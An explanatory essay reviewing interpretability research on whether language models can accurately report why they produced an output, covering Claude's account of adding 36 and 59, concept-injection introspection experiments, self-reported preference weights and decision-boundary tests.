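A language model will usually give a reason for its answer when asked. Researchers can then look inside the network to check whether the reason is correct.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers used attribution graphs and found two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the pathways give the right answer.

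When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums without a guide.

The explanation leaves out the rough estimate and describes carrying, which is not part of either pathway. It is partly right about the last digit, since one pathway does combine the 6 with the 9. The evidence that Claude did not carry is not conclusive, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and the school method is a good one.

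The case leaves open whether Claude could have described the pathways. While it writes the explanation, its attention heads can read the keys and values stored at the earlier positions, so some information about the pathways may be available. Nothing in the explanation suggests that Claude used this information. Someone who had never looked inside the model would have guessed the same explanation, so it fails the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, which compares a person's account of their own behavior with what observers would guess.

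Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own internal state as introspective:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state, so it would change if the state changed.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the network. The model does not just read its own earlier text and draw a conclusion.
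- *Metacognitive representation*: the network registers that it is in the state before or while describing it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

Claude's account of its addition fails the first condition. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may fail the second, because the right training would make it say so even if it had no access to its own design.

### Reporting weights learned from examples

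A language model's stated preference for large apartments may simply reflect what most people like. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models random preferences and then applying policy capturing, as Morris and colleagues did with people.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights.

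They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used regression to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. These fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the fitted weights.

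| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models' reports explained a quarter or slightly more of the variation in the fitted weights, and over half after the further training. The original models' reports show that common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their choices, because they chose and reported in separate conversations.

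That training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. When they chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. General knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation here, since a model could use the same ideas about Jean Valjean for both the choice and the report.

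Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose small condos may also train it to say that it prefers them, without that statement depending on the mechanism that makes the choice. One could test this by altering the preference inside the trained network and checking whether the statement changed too.

They compare the trained models' accuracy with the best human result, a correlation of about 0.80 in one of Morris and colleagues' studies of imaginary homes. The figures are not quite comparable, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while the figures for models pool 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice. The people had also received no training in reporting their weights.

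### Finding the point where the answer changes

Someone who gets an unwelcome decision may care more about what would have changed it than about the model's weights. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could identify what would have changed their own predictions.

In one task, the models predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's prediction for all 1,600 combinations of these features, so they knew where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each house so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and looked up its actual prediction for the altered house.

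The alterations nearly always reversed the prediction, but they were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a cheaper house so that its predicted price rose above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the set, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. o3 would have priced such a house above $1.5 million, but we can learn almost nothing from this about how it judged the original one.

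When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, the models tended to change too little. In a task of predicting income from age and education, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found the smallest sufficient change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Unstable predictions don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the alterations that had originally failed still failed under every wording. Models that reason in writing did no better than the others, although in principle they could have tried several alterations before answering. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

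These results are compatible with the fairly accurate reports of weights. A model might correctly report that floor area counts for more than bedrooms and still misstate where the total crosses the threshold, because the crossing point depends on all the weights together and on the house it started from.

### Detecting an inserted concept

To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey did this by inserting concepts into several Claude models:

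1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can insert thoughts into its network.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream and ask whether the model detects an inserted thought and, if so, what it is about.

An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

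Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey inserted the vectors at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

In one of the failures, Lindsey inserted the concept of an ocean. The model wrote that it did not detect any inserted thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept had clearly influenced this response, just as the position of the stockings had influenced the shoppers who denied its effect.

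In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the vector for bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. In the choice blindness experiments, by contrast, the experimenter changed only the photograph, and people defended a choice they had not made.

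*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected an inserted concept much more often than they named it correctly. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. It named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words unrelated to the inserted concept.

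Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. On this view, a model sometimes names the right concept only because the inserted vector makes it more likely to mention that concept anyway. In support, they found that Qwen named far fewer concepts correctly when they stopped adding the vector before the model began to answer.

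In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model can also retrieve the content of an insertion. They inserted one of nine concepts while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed earlier text. The model normally denied any insertion, but its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of one, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

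The same document increased how much information the recovered concept gave about the inserted one, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the model retrieved about a third of the available information. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method does not distinguish recognising a concept from merely becoming more likely to say it.

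### Simpler explanations of the successes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these results do not establish introspection. A model that claims to detect an inserted thought may be reacting to any irregularity, including one in the prompt. To test this, they added trials in which they made the prompt irregular but did not alter the activations directly. A model that inspects its internal states should be able to distinguish these trials from real insertions, but three open models could not do so reliably.

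Singh and colleagues make a similar objection to experiments that compute labels from a model's own activations, show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Success doesn't establish that the model can monitor its activations, because they found that classifiers with access only to the input did equally well. If the labels follow whether a sentence is cheerful, for example, the model can learn them by reading the sentences. When the researchers changed the labels so that the meaning of the task no longer helped, the models' accuracy fell close to chance.

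Singh and colleagues argue more broadly that, even without these flaws, success on such tasks would not be enough to establish introspection. Every calculation in a language model uses internal states. A model uses its own activations to classify a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, which takes as input a representation of another of the network's computations. They hold that behaviour alone cannot establish that such a process exists.

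Some earlier experiments count against the idea that models react to just any irregularity. When Lindsey inserted a concept into Claude models' activations while they read an unrelated sentence, the models could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so they did not simply confuse the insertion with text. Lederman and Mahowald put an out-of-place word into two models' earlier replies, and neither model claimed to detect an inserted thought unless the researchers had also inserted a vector. Singh and colleagues could not repeat their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can change those models' activations. The Claude models may differ from the ones they tested in the ability to tell an inserted concept from other irregularities.

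Other controls by Lederman and Mahowald support the critics' caution. At one of the settings where Qwen's reports seemed most trustworthy, the inserted vectors also led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It detected real insertions more often than it made either false claim, which suggests that the vectors produce both some false claims and some real detection.

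How often a model reports an anomaly also depends on its tendency to answer yes. In a study of Gemma-3-27B cited by Singh and colleagues, Macar and colleagues found an anomaly-detection circuit spread over many components. Adding a single learned vector increased the model's reports of insertions by about 75% and left most of the underlying computation unchanged. The circuit is evidence about how detection works, but it could be a general anomaly detector of the kind Singh and colleagues describe.

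Explaining outputs may not require introspection in the strong sense. An accurate report of what caused a model's answer would still be useful if it came from ordinary processing. However, the report would have to depend on the actual cause, which is difficult to show.

### Which representations can reach a report

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the internal representations that Claude can put into words (Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, then averaged the result over a thousand texts. Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token. Moving the residual stream along the direction for "spider"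 makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later in the text.

Typically, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients from which they calculate it.

The J-space seems to carry most of what the model can report. In one experiment, Claude silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split their vector for each item into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another sport's put that sport among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

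Much of the model's other processing does not depend on the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters fit on a line, but the J-space contains almost no numbers while it does this. When someone asks for the line length, the number appears in the J-space and Claude can report it. In one case it answered "46". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties, Claude answered "65" but went on breaking its lines in the same place.

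A report can therefore be true and still come from a different representation than the one that caused the output. Suppose Claude correctly explained that it had started a new line because the previous one had reached 46 characters. Changing the internal representation of the number used in the explanation would change the explanation but not the line break. Similarly, when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a question about a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish.

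The method identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the model's reportable representations only approximately. So Claude's knowledge of the line length might have been reportable even though the method didn't detect it.

### Does a short report have to be wrong?

One might think that an accurate self-report is impossible in principle, because reports are short and the causes are many:

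1. A self-report names only a few causes.
2. Hundreds of components contributed to the output, and no small number of them account for most of it.
3. A report is accurate only if the causes it names account for most of the output.
4. So the self-report is inaccurate.

The argument relies on two different ways of counting causes. In the second premise, each cause is a component, but a report usually names attributes, such as size or price, and many components can represent the same attribute.

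The invented network with 201 components can illustrate this. Suppose it is choosing between apartments A and B, and its components respond to these attributes:

| Attribute | Components that carry it | Contribution to the margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| A is larger | 120 small components | +2.40 |
| A has better light | 80 small components | +1.60 |
| A costs more | The opposing component | −3.49 |

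"Size added 2.4, light added 1.6 and price took away 3.5" is a very accurate report of why A won by 0.51. It groups the effects of all 201 components under three causes, without naming any component. Plunkett and colleagues tested models on reports of this kind, and Morris and colleagues tested people.

In general, a component may respond to several attributes. If cᵢⱼ is the part of component i's contribution that comes from attribute j, then

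margin = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ.

Adding up the terms for one component gives that component's contribution, and adding up the terms for one attribute gives that attribute's total weight. Someone can get every attribute's total weight right without any information about how that weight is divided among the components.

Such a summary works only if the attributes' effects are additive. If an apartment had to be both large and well lit to be chosen, separate weights for size and light would be misleading. The summary also requires a description that the many signals share. If the two hundred small components responded to two hundred unrelated features, as can happen when an output results from interference, "many small influences" would be true but would not help anyone predict what the network would do next. The argument succeeds for such outputs, and no short report of their causes can be adequate.

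Some strange outputs have a short explanation that nobody would guess. When GPT-2 small named Courtney instead of Sara, the word "bone" contributed to the error. A model could report that in one sentence, but neither general knowledge nor common sense suggests it.

Mayne and colleagues' results also show that brevity is not the main obstacle. Their tasks involved only two to four features, and the smallest change that would reverse a prediction could be stated in one line, but the models still missed it about 85% of the time.

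### Why reports go wrong

A language model's report about what caused its output can be inaccurate because the relevant information never reaches the part of the computation that produces the report, because the report leaves out information that was available, or because it gives the usual cause of such an output rather than the actual one. Each explanation suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
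|---|---|---|
| Lack of access | Change the cause inside the network and ask for a new report | The output changes but the report does not |
| Loss in summarising | Ask directly about the missing cause | The model reports it correctly |
| Inference from general theory | Ask people or other models to guess the cause | Their guesses match the report, including its mistakes |

A summary can leave out something important even when everything in it is true. If the network's report in the example listed only size and light as the reasons for choosing A, a reader would assume the choice was not close. But a slightly stronger effect of price would have reversed it.

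More than one explanation can apply at once. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 looks like an inference from general theory, since any adult who had been to school could have given it. But a model might fall back on theory because it has no access to the real process, or because the prompt seems to call for the textbook explanation. A more specific question, such as whether it had estimated the size of the sum, might help distinguish these two causes. A correct yes would still need to be compared with answers about methods the model had not used, because a model that tends to agree would say yes to those too.

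In the study by Plunkett and colleagues, the original models' low scores rule out general theory as the source of the accurate reports, but they don't explain the remaining inaccuracy. The improvement after training suggests that the models had some relevant information they had not expressed, although training may instead have created new connections between preferences and reports. The signal that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in Qwen's intermediate layers is a clearer example of information present in the network but usually missing from the answer.

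### How far the comparison with people goes

Models' errors resemble people's in some ways. Claude explained its addition with a familiar method, much as the shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Lederman and Mahowald liken their results to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since the models seem to detect that something has happened and then make up what it was. Both people and models report more accurately how much weight they gave each attribute when they make many choices between options with clearly listed attributes.

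The resemblance is weak evidence that people and models explain themselves through the same mechanism. Language models learn from human writing, including people's explanations of their own behaviour, so they could reproduce typical human mistakes just by imitating those explanations.

Researchers can check a network's explanation of a single output by running the network again on the same prompt with one thing changed, since no memory of the first run affects the second. They can't check a shopper's explanation this way, because the shopper can't repeat a first choice with the stockings in a different order.

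Researchers can detect influences on a model's output that are far too small for a person to find by watching their own choices. Two runs are enough because they can read the margin between possible outputs directly instead of estimating it from choices. They need precise arithmetic, since rounding can shift the margin by more than a weak signal does.

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits a model used on a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Outside researchers cannot examine the circuits of models whose developers keep the weights private. Attribution graphs are also incomplete, so when one conflicts with a model's explanation, the graph may be missing something. Researchers can test the disputed factor by changing it, running the network again and seeing whether the output changes.
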